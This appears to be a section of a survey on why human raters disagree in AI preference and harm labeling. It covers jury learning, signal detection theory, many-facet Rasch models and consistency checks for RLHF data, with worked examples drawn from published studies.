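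### Rewards for particular raters and groups

A predicted distribution shows how much people disagree but not who holds which view. A reward model can keep track of who holds which view by taking the rater or the rater's group as an input. It learns r(A, j) for rater j or r(A, g) for group g instead of r(A), and the Bradley-Terry formula then applies to each rater or group separately.

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used this approach to classify toxic online comments. Their data contained 107,620 comments, each with ratings from five of 17,280 people. The method works in three steps:

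1. Train a model to predict how each person would rate a new comment, using the text, the person's past ratings and group characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The group characteristics help when a person has rated few comments.
2. Let the developer or moderator choose a jury, such as six women and six men, and draw many juries of that kind from the dataset.
3. Predict each juror's rating, average the ratings within each jury, and use the median result across juries.

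The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, they included far more non-white and non-binary people than the original dataset would have supplied. Their juries changed 14% of the classifications.

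A jury still produces one verdict, because a comment either stays up or comes down. Preserving the raters' differences lets the developer decide openly how to combine them. A developer with a separate reward for each group can try to serve the worst-off group as well as possible, which Xu and colleagues note is the aim of MaxMin-RLHF. Suppose 80% of users rate answer A at 3 and the rest rate it at −2, while everyone rates answer B at 1. Answer A has the higher average, 2 compared with 1, but MaxMin-RLHF would choose B. A chatbot could also give different users different answers, so many questions would not need a single verdict.

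A person's demographic group only roughly predicts their individual judgments. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, reports that race, gender and politics often correlate with judgments of toxic language but explain little about judgments in some less socially charged tasks. In judgments of offensiveness, people's moral values mattered more than their geographic or cultural background. Adding demographic information to a model may therefore improve it only slightly. Modeling individuals avoids this problem but requires many labels from each person. It also makes sense only if people have stable preferences, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out.

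### From disagreement to values

None of these methods shows that the differences they preserve are differences in values. In jury learning, Gordon and colleagues justify listening to some raters more than others both because raters have different values and experiences and because members of the LGBTQ+ community may be better informed about transphobic comments. If those raters recognize an insult that others miss, the disagreement is partly about what the comment means. The other raters might change their labels if someone explained the insult to them.

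The Diverging Preferences study has a similar gap. The researchers assigned causes of disagreement by reading pairs of answers and did not measure what each rater had perceived. When three of them independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement (unweighted kappa) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. They agreed moderately about which differences between the answers could have divided the raters, but this is not evidence of what each rater was thinking.

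Verbosity, the most common cause, shows the difficulty. In one MultiPref pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer spent 356 words on factors to consider, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Let A be the long answer, and suppose that raters care about how informative and how brief an answer is. There are at least two ways they could split:

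| Explanation | Rater | Perceived differences (informative, brief) | Priorities | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different perceptions | 4 | (+2, −1) | (1, 1) | +1 | A |
| Different perceptions | 5 | (0, −1) | (1, 1) | −1 | B |
| Different priorities | 6 | (+1, −1) | (2, 1) | +1 | A |
| Different priorities | 7 | (+1, −1) | (1, 2) | −1 | B |

Raters 4 and 5 care equally about both qualities, but rater 5 already knows everything in the long answer. Raters 6 and 7 agree about what the long answer offers but differ in how much they want it. A researcher who saw only the texts and the labels would attribute both disagreements to verbosity. Asking raters to judge informativeness separately would help distinguish the two.

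Some of the other causes don't fit the label "predilections" well either. When raters interpret a request differently, as in the PostgreSQL example, asking the user could resolve the disagreement. Disagreements about complexity may depend on what raters already know. For example, one answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, which only some raters would understand.

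The 14% and 24% figures for errors are also uncertain and could be too low, though nobody has measured by how much. Zhang and colleagues say that errors can be hard to detect, and that raters may perceive their impact differently. The researchers could have missed some errors themselves. If only one rater noticed a false claim in the longer of two answers, a researcher who overlooked it would probably attribute the disagreement to length.

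### When taste is the simplest explanation

Taste is still the most natural explanation for many disagreements about style. In another MultiPref pair, a user asked for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. One answer opened with a "mumbling pot" and the other with a "kitchen-bramble". Raters who preferred different openings may simply have liked different verses. One of them might have heard a rhythm closer to Carroll's, but there is no reason to assume so without evidence. Taste is also the most natural explanation for many disagreements about format, because anyone can see whether an answer uses headings or a numbered list.

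The case that disagreement reflects taste is stronger when a rater makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, such as picking the shorter answer on both familiar and unfamiliar topics. It is also stronger if a personal reward model predicts that rater's choices better than a shared one does.

Disagreements about safety are harder to interpret, even though they seem closer to what people usually mean by values. One MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer said there were none, while the other offered some. Two raters might choose differently because one cares more about animal welfare, or because they care equally but disagree about whether mild punishment harms an animal. In the second case, evidence about the effects of punishment could change a rater's choice, and a reward model that preserved both labels as values would preserve a mistaken belief.

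## The view that raters differ in what they detect and where they draw the line

Two raters who care equally about safety can disagree about whether an output is harmful. One may have missed a dangerous detail, or both may have felt the same slight suspicion but only one thought it strong enough to report. Signal detection theory measures these two differences separately. It grew out of work in the 1940s and 1950s on problems such as reading radar signals, and psychologists now use it to study perception and memory.

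### Evidence and a threshold

Suppose a rater answers yes or no to the question "Is this output harmful?" The theory assumes that each output gives the rater some amount of evidence of harm, x. Harmful outputs produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies. A harmless answer about kitchen knives may look alarming, and a dangerous instruction may go unnoticed in a long reply. The values of x for harmless outputs form one bell curve, and the values for harmful outputs form an overlapping one further to the right.

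The rater says yes when x is above a threshold. Because the curves overlap, every threshold leads to some errors. A lower one catches more harmful outputs but also flags more harmless ones.

The hit rate H is the share of harmful outputs that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless outputs that the rater flags. If both curves have the same spread, these two rates are enough to calculate the rater's sensitivity d′ and threshold c:

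d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of Φ from the previous section, so z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the values below it. For example, z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1.

The formulas follow from placing the center of the harmless curve at 0, the center of the harmful curve at d′ and the rater's threshold at t, with the spread of the curves as the unit. The share of harmless outputs above t is F, so t = −z(F). The share of harmful outputs above t is H, so d′ − t = z(H). Adding the two equations gives the distance between the centers, d′ = z(H) − z(F). The signed distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the centers is c = t − d′/2. At c = 0, the rater misses harmful outputs at the same rate as they flag harmless ones. A negative c means that the rater flags outputs readily, and a positive c means that they need more evidence.

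### Three raters

| Rater | H | F | d′ | c | Correct answers if half the outputs are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| B | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.05 | −1.03 | 74% |
| C | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |

For rater B, z(0.98) ≈ 2.05 and z(0.50) = 0, so d′ ≈ 2.05 and c ≈ −1.03. B tells harmful outputs from harmless ones as well as A does, but flags outputs on weaker evidence. As a result, B's share of correct answers is much lower than A's and only a little higher than C's. Asking B to require stronger evidence before flagging could bring B's labels close to A's. The same request would not help C, who would need training, more time or better information.

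The pattern of disagreement differs too. If A and B received identical evidence from every output, they would still disagree about 34% of the harmless outputs and 14% of the harmful ones, and B would always be the one who flagged the output. If A's and C's evidence varied independently within the harmful outputs and within the harmless ones, they would disagree about 37% of outputs. If half of all outputs were harmful, A and C would each be the one who flagged the output in half of these cases, so they would flag the same number overall. A developer who compared only how often people flag would then notice that B differs from A but not that C does.

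Averaging doesn't remove a threshold that all raters share, just as it doesn't remove any other shared error. If every rater drew the line where B does, they would label harmless outputs harmful half the time.

### The best threshold

Rater B's threshold is not necessarily a mistake, because the best place to draw the line depends on how common harmful outputs are and how bad each kind of error is. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the general rule. The rater should flag an output when its evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a harmful output as from a harmless one:

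β* = [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

Here C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, and C_M is the cost of missing a harmful output. V_H and V_CR are the benefits of correctly flagging a harmful output and correctly passing a harmless one. If we set both benefits to zero, the second bracket becomes C_FA / C_M. If the bell curves have equal spread, the best threshold is c = ln(β*) / d′.

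If half the outputs are harmful and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β* = 1 and the best threshold is c = 0, which is rater A's threshold. If a miss is four times as bad, β* = 0.25 and the best threshold for a rater with A's sensitivity is about −0.69. B's threshold is best if a miss is about eight times as bad. If only one output in ten is harmful, A's threshold suits someone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, and B's suits someone who considers it about 74 times as bad.

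Raters with identical values may also need different thresholds. Suppose A and C both consider a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, and half the outputs are harmful. At their best thresholds, A would flag 95% of harmful outputs and 38% of harmless ones, while C would flag 97% and 81%. C flags almost everything because C has weaker evidence and missing a harmful output is the worse error. A developer who saw only their false-alarm rates might conclude that C cares more about safety. Raters may also set different thresholds because they weigh the errors differently, so a difference in c does not always reflect a difference in perception.

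### From yes-or-no answers to scales and pairs

A rating scale needs several thresholds. On a scale from 0 to 4, the rater has one threshold for giving at least 1, a higher one for giving at least 2, and so on. Suppose a rater's d′ is 2 and their four thresholds lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, counted from the center of the harmless curve:

| Score | Share of harmful outputs | Share of harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
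| At least 1 | 98% | 50% |
| At least 2 | 84% | 16% |
| At least 3 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.1% |

Counting every score of 1 or more as "harmful" gives rater B's hit and false-alarm rates, and counting only scores of 2 or more gives rater A's. All four rows have the same d′. The AUROC from the previous section is the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate across all possible thresholds. It equals Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.92 when d′ is 2 and 0.76 when d′ is 1.

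The spacing of the thresholds also affects the ratings. A rater whose thresholds lie close together gives mostly 0s and 4s, while one whose outer thresholds lie far apart gives mostly middle ratings. One person's 3 may therefore reflect the same evidence as another's 4.

People who label emotions in text differ in how readily they report an emotion. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, analyzed 211,225 sets of labels from 82 raters, who could choose several emotions for each text, and compared each rater with others who had read the same texts. Most raters chose about as many emotions as the others did, but a few chose many more. For particular pairs of emotions, such as anger and annoyance, some raters chose both together more often than their overall habits would predict, and others did so less often than predicted. A rater may therefore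 have a different threshold for each emotion as well as a general tendency to report many emotions or few.

In a second dataset, people rated each emotion from 0 to 3. Öhman and colleagues separated disagreement about whether an emotion was present from disagreement about its strength among those who saw it. Disagreement about presence varied widely between emotions and was about twice as high for fear as for anger, while disagreement about strength was similar for all six. Neither dataset has reference answers, so the results cannot show whether people who report more emotions are better at detecting them.

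Paired choices work differently. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person comparing two things chooses whichever produces the stronger impression at that moment. If a rater must pick the more harmful of two outputs, with evidence x₁ and x₂, the probability of picking the first is

P(x₁ > x₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average amounts of evidence and σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads. For one harmful and one harmless output, this becomes Φ(d′/√2). Raters A and B would pick the harmful output 92% to 93% of the time, and C 76% of the time. Their thresholds make no difference, because subtracting the same t from x₁ and x₂ does not change which is larger. A developer can therefore avoid differences in thresholds by collecting comparisons, but then won't learn whether a rater would accept either output.

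The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure, with the sigmoid function in place of Φ. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning uses Thurstone's formula itself, but the spread can include differences between people as well as variation in one person's impressions.

The threshold cancels only if the rater compares the evidence directly. Some raters may instead judge separately whether each output is harmful and choose at random if both get the same verdict. They would pick the harmful output with probability ½(1 + H − F), which is 84% for rater A and 74% for rater B, so their thresholds would affect their choices. A rater who decides whether each answer contains an error before choosing the better one may work this way.

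### Where reference items come from

Calculating H and F requires a test set of outputs already known to be harmful or harmless. The set must include both kinds, since a rater who flags every harmful output may be flagging everything. It must also be fairly large. With 20 harmful and 20 harmless items, the standard error of rater A's d′ is about 0.5, too large to distinguish A from C reliably. With 100 of each, it is about 0.2. On a short test, a rater may also make no errors of one kind, which makes z infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of harmful items, then adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of harmless items. Ten hits out of ten then become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

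Memory researchers know the correct answers because they chose which faces or words to show, but for matters of judgment someone has to supply them. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* (Huang and Ferreira, 2020) studies whether sentences sound acceptable to native speakers and takes the correct answers from linguistic theory. In its worked example, a participant accepts 20 of 25 sentences that linguistic theory allows and 10 of 25 that it rules out. This gives H = 0.8, F = 0.4, d′ ≈ 1.10 and c ≈ −0.29, a slight lean toward accepting. A low d′ in such a study could mean that the participant is insensitive to grammar or that the linguistic theory is wrong.

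*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) contains an early proposal to apply signal detection theory to people who label training data. The researchers, who worked at Facebook, wanted to know whether labelers treated posts from different groups of users alike when deciding if a post broke a policy against bullying. An expert in the policy would label a subset of the posts as the reference. The researchers would then calculate d′ and the threshold for each group of posts, and use the best-threshold formula in reverse to find how serious each type of error would have to be, relative to the other, to justify the labelers' decisions. The company could then see if labelers behaved as if wrongly removing a post mattered less when one group had written it, and ask whether that was intended. The paper reports no results from labelers.

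Bakalar and colleagues prefer this to comparing error rates because easy posts can distort those rates. Nobody would mistake "Happy birthday!" for bullying, so a group that writes many such posts will have a low false-alarm rate wherever the labelers draw the line. But easy items also distort d′ and c. Suppose rater A has judged 100 ordinary harmless outputs, and we add 100 obviously harmless ones. If A flags none of them, A's false-alarm rate falls from 16% to 8%, d′ rises from 2.0 to 2.4 and c moves from 0 to 0.2. A would appear more perceptive and more reluctant to flag, although A had not changed. The evidence from harmless outputs no longer follows a single bell curve, and Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot handle such mixtures. Comparisons between raters are therefore safest when everyone judges the same items.

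They also point out that d′ can be low because the posts are hard for anyone to judge, or because the labelers are rushing and don't mind making mistakes about a particular group.

### Responsiveness to severity

A study from Google asks a similar question about rating scales. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, start from the idea that output i has a true severity V_i, which nobody can observe directly. Rater j perceives a severity of f_j(V_i), and the more severe the output seems, the more likely the rater is to give it a high score:

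P(score of at least k) = M_jk(f_j(V_i))

The function f_j stands for what the rater perceives, and M_jk for how the rater turns this perception into a score. Unlike the simple version of signal detection theory, the model does not assume bell curves. But the scores depend only on the two functions combined. If one rater perceives every output as half as severe as another rater does, but also has thresholds half as high, the two will give the same scores. Mishra and colleagues therefore measure how the scores respond to severity overall, using two metrics that compare the scores with a reference marking each output as safe or unsafe:

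- Monotonic precision area is high if each step up the scale goes with a larger share of unsafe outputs. If 20% of the outputs that a group scores 1 are unsafe, and so are 20% of those it scores 2, the step from 1 to 2 says nothing about severity and the metric is lower.
- Weighted recall area is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A tie counts as a failure.

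Neither metric can replace d′. Mishra and colleagues simulated raters lowering some of their scores without changing what they perceived, and weighted recall area fell clearly. Changing only where raters draw the line can therefore make them look worse at telling safe outputs from unsafe ones. Monotonic precision area hardly changed in this test, but it dropped when simulated raters gave 0 to mild items and random higher scores to severe ones.

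Mishra and colleagues' first dataset contains AI-generated images and their prompts. Crowd raters scored each image from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and five experts labeled it safe or unsafe using detailed guidelines. The researchers divided the crowd raters into 30 groups by ethnicity, age and gender, and took the most common score within each group. For an image made from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory", 35 raters gave scores ranging from 0 to 4, and 14 of them chose 2.

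When the study used the experts' labels as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area but a weighted recall area similar to that of other groups. They separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did, but a higher score from them was a less reliable sign that the experts would object. For sexual images, monotonic precision area was 0.34 for Latinx raters and 0.45 for white raters, while weighted recall area was 0.62 and 0.64. Crowd raters as a whole responded less to the severity of biased images than to the severity of sexual or violent ones. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to bias being harder to judge objectively.

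They also report that Latinx and Black raters were the most responsive to bias, and suggest that the experts' guidelines may reflect these groups' experiences. The evidence for this is weak, because Black raters had a combined score of 0.296 and white raters 0.294, a difference well within the 0.01 margin of error.

The second dataset is the collection of online comments that Gordon and colleagues used for jury learning, and here the reference came from the other raters. Groups that considered religion important and LGBTQ+ groups had a lower monotonic precision area, while groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores. Mishra and colleagues cite an explanation from Kumar and colleagues, who collected the comments, that younger people may have known the slang and styles of attack best because they were the most active users of the sites the comments came from. If so, the groups differed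 partly in what they could recognize.

### Whose reference?

Critics can object that a reference answer about harm depends on somebody's values. If experts decide that an insult is harmless, a rater who considers it harmful is counted as making a false alarm, and their d′ falls. An analyst using signal detection theory would then mistake a moral disagreement for a weaker ability to detect harm.

Mishra and colleagues respond by using two references, the experts' labels and one built from the crowd's scores. They leave a group's own scores out of the crowd reference to avoid comparing the group with itself. They then turn the remaining scores into safe and unsafe labels by cutting the scale at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, and average the results.

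The groups that seemed least responsive differed depending on the reference. On the image data, Black groups had the lowest values on both metrics when the crowd was the reference, but not when the experts were. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may not capture severity as historically marginalized groups perceive it, while the guidelines may have covered these groups' concerns. Their data can't confirm this explanation, but because the results depend on the reference, a low value alone is not enough to establish poor perception.

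A second reference shows which conclusions depend on whose judgment the developer treats as correct, but it does not remove the objection, because the crowd has values too. Mishra and colleagues say nobody should use their metrics to exclude groups, and recommend reading the outputs on which a group differs before deciding what to do with its scores. They also suggest choosing the most responsive raters from every group. This keeps each group represented, but it favors the members whose judgments most resemble the reference.

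The objection is weakest when the reference concerns a fact, such as whether the steps in an answer would produce a toxic gas. It is also weak when the developer has hired raters to apply its own policy, the second of the roles Coyne distinguishes. In that case d′ measures how well they apply the policy, not whether the policy is right. But if raters are supposed to speak for a community, no expert can settle the correct answer for them.

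### Many-facet Rasch models

Educational testers face a related problem when strict and lenient examiners grade different essays. Many-facet Rasch models estimate how strict each rater is from the ratings alone, without any reference answers. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write the model for hate speech as

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability that rater j chooses answer k, such as "strongly agree", when asked question i about comment n, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the answer one step lower, such as "agree". θ_n is the hatefulness of the comment, and δ_i is how much hatefulness the question requires. A question about genocide has a higher δ_i than one about disrespect. τ_k is the threshold for the step from answer k−1 to answer k.

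The remaining term, α_j, is the rater's severity. A rater with a high α_j has a higher threshold for giving a high score, and so flags less. Suppose a rater with α_j = 0 is equally likely to choose "agree" and "strongly agree". When a rater with α_j = 1 gives one of these two answers, it is "strongly agree" 27% of the time. For a rater with α_j = −1, it is 73%.

Severity resembles c in signal detection theory, but the standard model has no parameter for differences between raters in d′. It assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, call potentially unrealistic. Generalized versions multiply the right-hand side by a discrimination parameter for each rater. This parameter sets how strongly the rater responds to differences between items, like the reliability β_j in the Bradley-Terry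 models described earlier. Mignemi and colleagues also let discrimination change over a session, as it might through practice or fatigue, and let a rating depend on the item the rater judged just before.

Working without reference answers limits the model in three ways. It estimates how hateful each comment is (θ_n) from the comment's ratings, so if all the raters overlook the same coded insult, the estimate will be low. It can measure a rater's severity only relative to the other raters in the data. And it needs raters to have items in common, which rules out most uses on PRISM, where only one person rated each answer.

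The clearest human results come from *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), which asked veterinary students and practitioners how much harm could follow if a claim in an AI-written answer were wrong and a vet acted on it. Three people rated each of 4,068 claims from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.467. In a Rasch model with separate thresholds for each expert, the experts had similar overall severities but substantially different thresholds for individual scores. All but one expert had thresholds in the right order, so that a 4 required more potential harm than a 3.

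Kartáč and colleagues conclude that the experts used the scale differently rather than inconsistently. The researchers then used the average thresholds to put each claim's harm potential on a common scale. Their conclusion is plausible, but their formula gives every expert the same discrimination, so it does not estimate who was more consistent. The formula also doesn't explain why thresholds differed. For example, one vet may give a 5 only when death is likely, while another gives it whenever an animal could suffer.

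Sachdeva and Boudol used the model to compare AI judges with people. They took 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, and asked nine language models the same questions about some of the comments. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from people, and found that all nine language models were less severe than the median person, meaning they flagged comments more readily. The language models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech overall, but generally less ready than their average severity would predict to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Based on the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the language models read the most extreme questions more literally than people do.

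The order of the questions also mattered. Most of the models became more severe when the researchers put the genocide question first instead of last. The change was statistically significant for four of the nine, whose odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring answers fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The comments were identical in both versions, so the change came from how the models answered.

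### Do groups read the question the same way?

If we give each rater a single severity, we assume that a strict rater is equally strict on every question. That assumption can be wrong if people understand a question differently. One group may take "Is it helpful?" to mean "Does it solve the problem?", while another may take it to mean "Is it thorough and polite?"

Test designers look for such questions by checking for differential item functioning, which Peh and colleagues define as people of equal ability but from different groups having different chances of answering a question correctly. Preference data have no test-taker ability to match on, but a researcher could instead match the outputs on how raters answered other questions.

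Suppose two groups judge many outputs for accuracy, clarity and completeness, and also say whether each one is helpful. The researcher sorts the judgments by the answers to the first three questions, and then compares the groups' answers about helpfulness:

| Answers to the other questions | Group 1: helpful | Group 1: not helpful | Group 2: helpful | Group 2: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
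| Mostly negative | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The Mantel-Haenszel test combines the rows into one odds ratio. For each row, let A and B be group 1's "helpful" and "not helpful" counts, C and D the same counts for group 2, and N the total:

odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

Each row contributes 16 to the top and 6 to the bottom, so the ratio is 32/12 ≈ 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the groups treat the question alike. Here, the odds that group 1 calls an output helpful are about 2.7 times group 2's, even when both have judged its accuracy, clarity and completeness similarly. General leniency would not explain this, because a group that is lenient about everything would also give more positive answers to the other three questions.

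The test would not show what causes the difference. Group 2 may understand the word "helpful" differently, or may understand it the same way but dislike long answers, since none of the other questions covers length. Asking some raters what they meant could help distinguish these explanations. The comparison also relies on both groups understanding the matching questions the same way.

In a related test, Sachdeva and Boudol examined whether the severity of their nine AI judges changed with the group that a comment attacked. Severity changed significantly in 82 of 126 combinations of judge and target group. All nine judges flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected from human raters' hatefulness scores, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. If the human raters had underestimated hatred of Muslims, a judge that recognized it correctly would have produced the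 same result.

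## The view that many labels express no settled preference

A rater who has no opinion about an answer still has to give it a score. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference data contain many such labels, which record neither what the rater perceived nor what the rater values. If these labels are random, averaging over many raters reduces their effect, but a model that preserves each rater's choices would treat the random labels as personal taste. The researchers therefore want developers to check whether a label reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

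### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The argument draws on older survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many people seemed to have answered without having a view. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that adding a "don't know" option changes survey results sharply.

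The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people sometimes choose one option over another but then give the rejected option a higher score. They also respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing. A constructed preference still carries some information, because it reflects considerations that mattered to the rater at the time, but a different wording might bring other considerations to mind.

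### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types:

| Type | What the rater did | Test | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answered without having a preference | Repeat the item later and see if the answer changes | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Formed a preference on the spot | Reword the item and see if the answer changes | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
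| Measurement artifact | Misread the task, rushed or reacted to the order of the answers | Change the order, and look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Expressed a real view, perhaps one not fully formed | Check that answers stay the same across times, wordings and orders, and fit answers to related items | Train on the label |

For two-way choices, the first test measures the share of repeated items on which a rater gives the same answer both times. Someone who chose at random would score about 50%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that many repeats gives only a rough estimate. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true rate is 75% could easily score from 55% to 95%. The tests also can't detect a rater who always understands "helpful" differently from everyone else, because that rater's answers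 would be consistent.

### Scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in existing data by searching for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

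Both figures include differences that a perfectly consistent rater would produce. PRISM raters scored answers, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have thought one answer was better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs one counts. When the researchers used a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs with the same minimum similarity, 55% were inconsistent.

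The 673 PluriHarms pairs came from 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the seven equivalent. In the other four, they considered one prompt more harmful, such as a request for a more graphic story about children abusing a cat. A careful rater should score that prompt higher, and in a separate analysis the researchers classified raters as consistent if they scored it more than 15 points higher, which happened 106 times. But the 35.7% figure includes large differences in either direction as inconsistencies, so these 106 cases make up 44% of its 240 inconsistencies.

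The separate analysis is a better guide. When prompts were equivalent, their scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases (16.7%). When one prompt was more harmful, raters scored the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 cases (7.9%).

Raters may not have seen even the equivalent prompts as equivalent. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. On average, raters scored the first version 14.9 points higher, while the gap for each of the other two equivalent pairs was about 1 point or less. Random answers would not favor one version, so raters probably reacted to the wording in similar ways or thought the first request was more dangerous.

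### The 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. The scores still differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as measurement artifacts and one (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. They classified the conflicting scores in the earlier Kanye example as a constructed preference, since a rater could see the neutral answer as either balanced or evasive. In one of the cases they classified as measurement artifacts, the rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the user's question.

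The researchers selected only repeats that differed by at least 15 points, so these percentages describe large inconsistencies, not labels in general. Kirk and colleagues, who created PRISM, had examined 44 different sets of identical answers without selecting for inconsistency. Their raters' scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8.

Ghafouri and colleagues also assigned the types by reading the exchanges, without applying the tests in the table. They judged, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases of greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or writing tasks. They see this pattern as support for their types, but it partly follows from how they assigned them. The pattern also does little to support their claim that the problem is worst for value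 judgments, because only four of the 44 cases concerned values and none of those was a non-attitude.

It is also unclear how many of the repeats happened at different times. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the rater's preferred model gave two answers to each message, and the rater scored both. If the answers were identical, the rater would have seen both copies at the same time. At least some of the published cases must come from these later turns, including one in which the user thanks the model for its advice. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, so some raters may have scored one copy and left the slider near the middle for the other. Such differences would be weak evidence about whether preferences last.

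### Consistency and harm ratings

Two of the paper's most prominent results use a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from a random grouping of that rater's prompts. A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict the rater's scores. Most raters averaged below 1, which suggests that most were not answering at random.

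Raters with below-median ratios scored content 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters push the data toward more permissive judgments.

However, a low ratio does not necessarily indicate a stable preference. A rater who gives every prompt about animal cruelty a 90 has a ratio of zero for that theme. A rater who gives the milder cat story a 40 and the graphic one a 90 has a higher ratio and looks less consistent, even though the researchers' own analysis of prompt pairs treats this difference as correct. The "consistent" half may therefore include many people who consider whole topics harmful and draw few distinctions within them.

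Ghafouri and colleagues used the same measure to find that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five raters and counted a score of 50 as the cutoff for harmful. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of low-ratio raters gave a different majority label for 17 prompts, and panels of high-ratio raters did so for 11. Since low-ratio raters give higher scores, choosing only them will push some borderline prompts above 50 whether or not their judgments are better. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

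### Asking the same people again

Studies that deliberately repeat items provide better evidence. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), 16 crowdworkers completed four language tasks and repeated them two weeks later. The tasks were to say whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or neither, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether a phrase referred to something (anaphora). The crowdworkers gave the same answer both times on 74.2% of items. The researchers had chosen 50 items per task on which earlier raters disagreed, so people might change their answers less often on ordinary items. Some of the changes may also reflect inattention.

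Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeated labels would show why raters disagree. An item may be a matter of opinion if raters agree with themselves but not with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they do neither. To check this, two researchers labeled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and even the labels they settled on after discussion did not explain which items had stable answers. The 44 PRISM cases also call for caution, because researchers inferred the cause of a changed score largely from the content.

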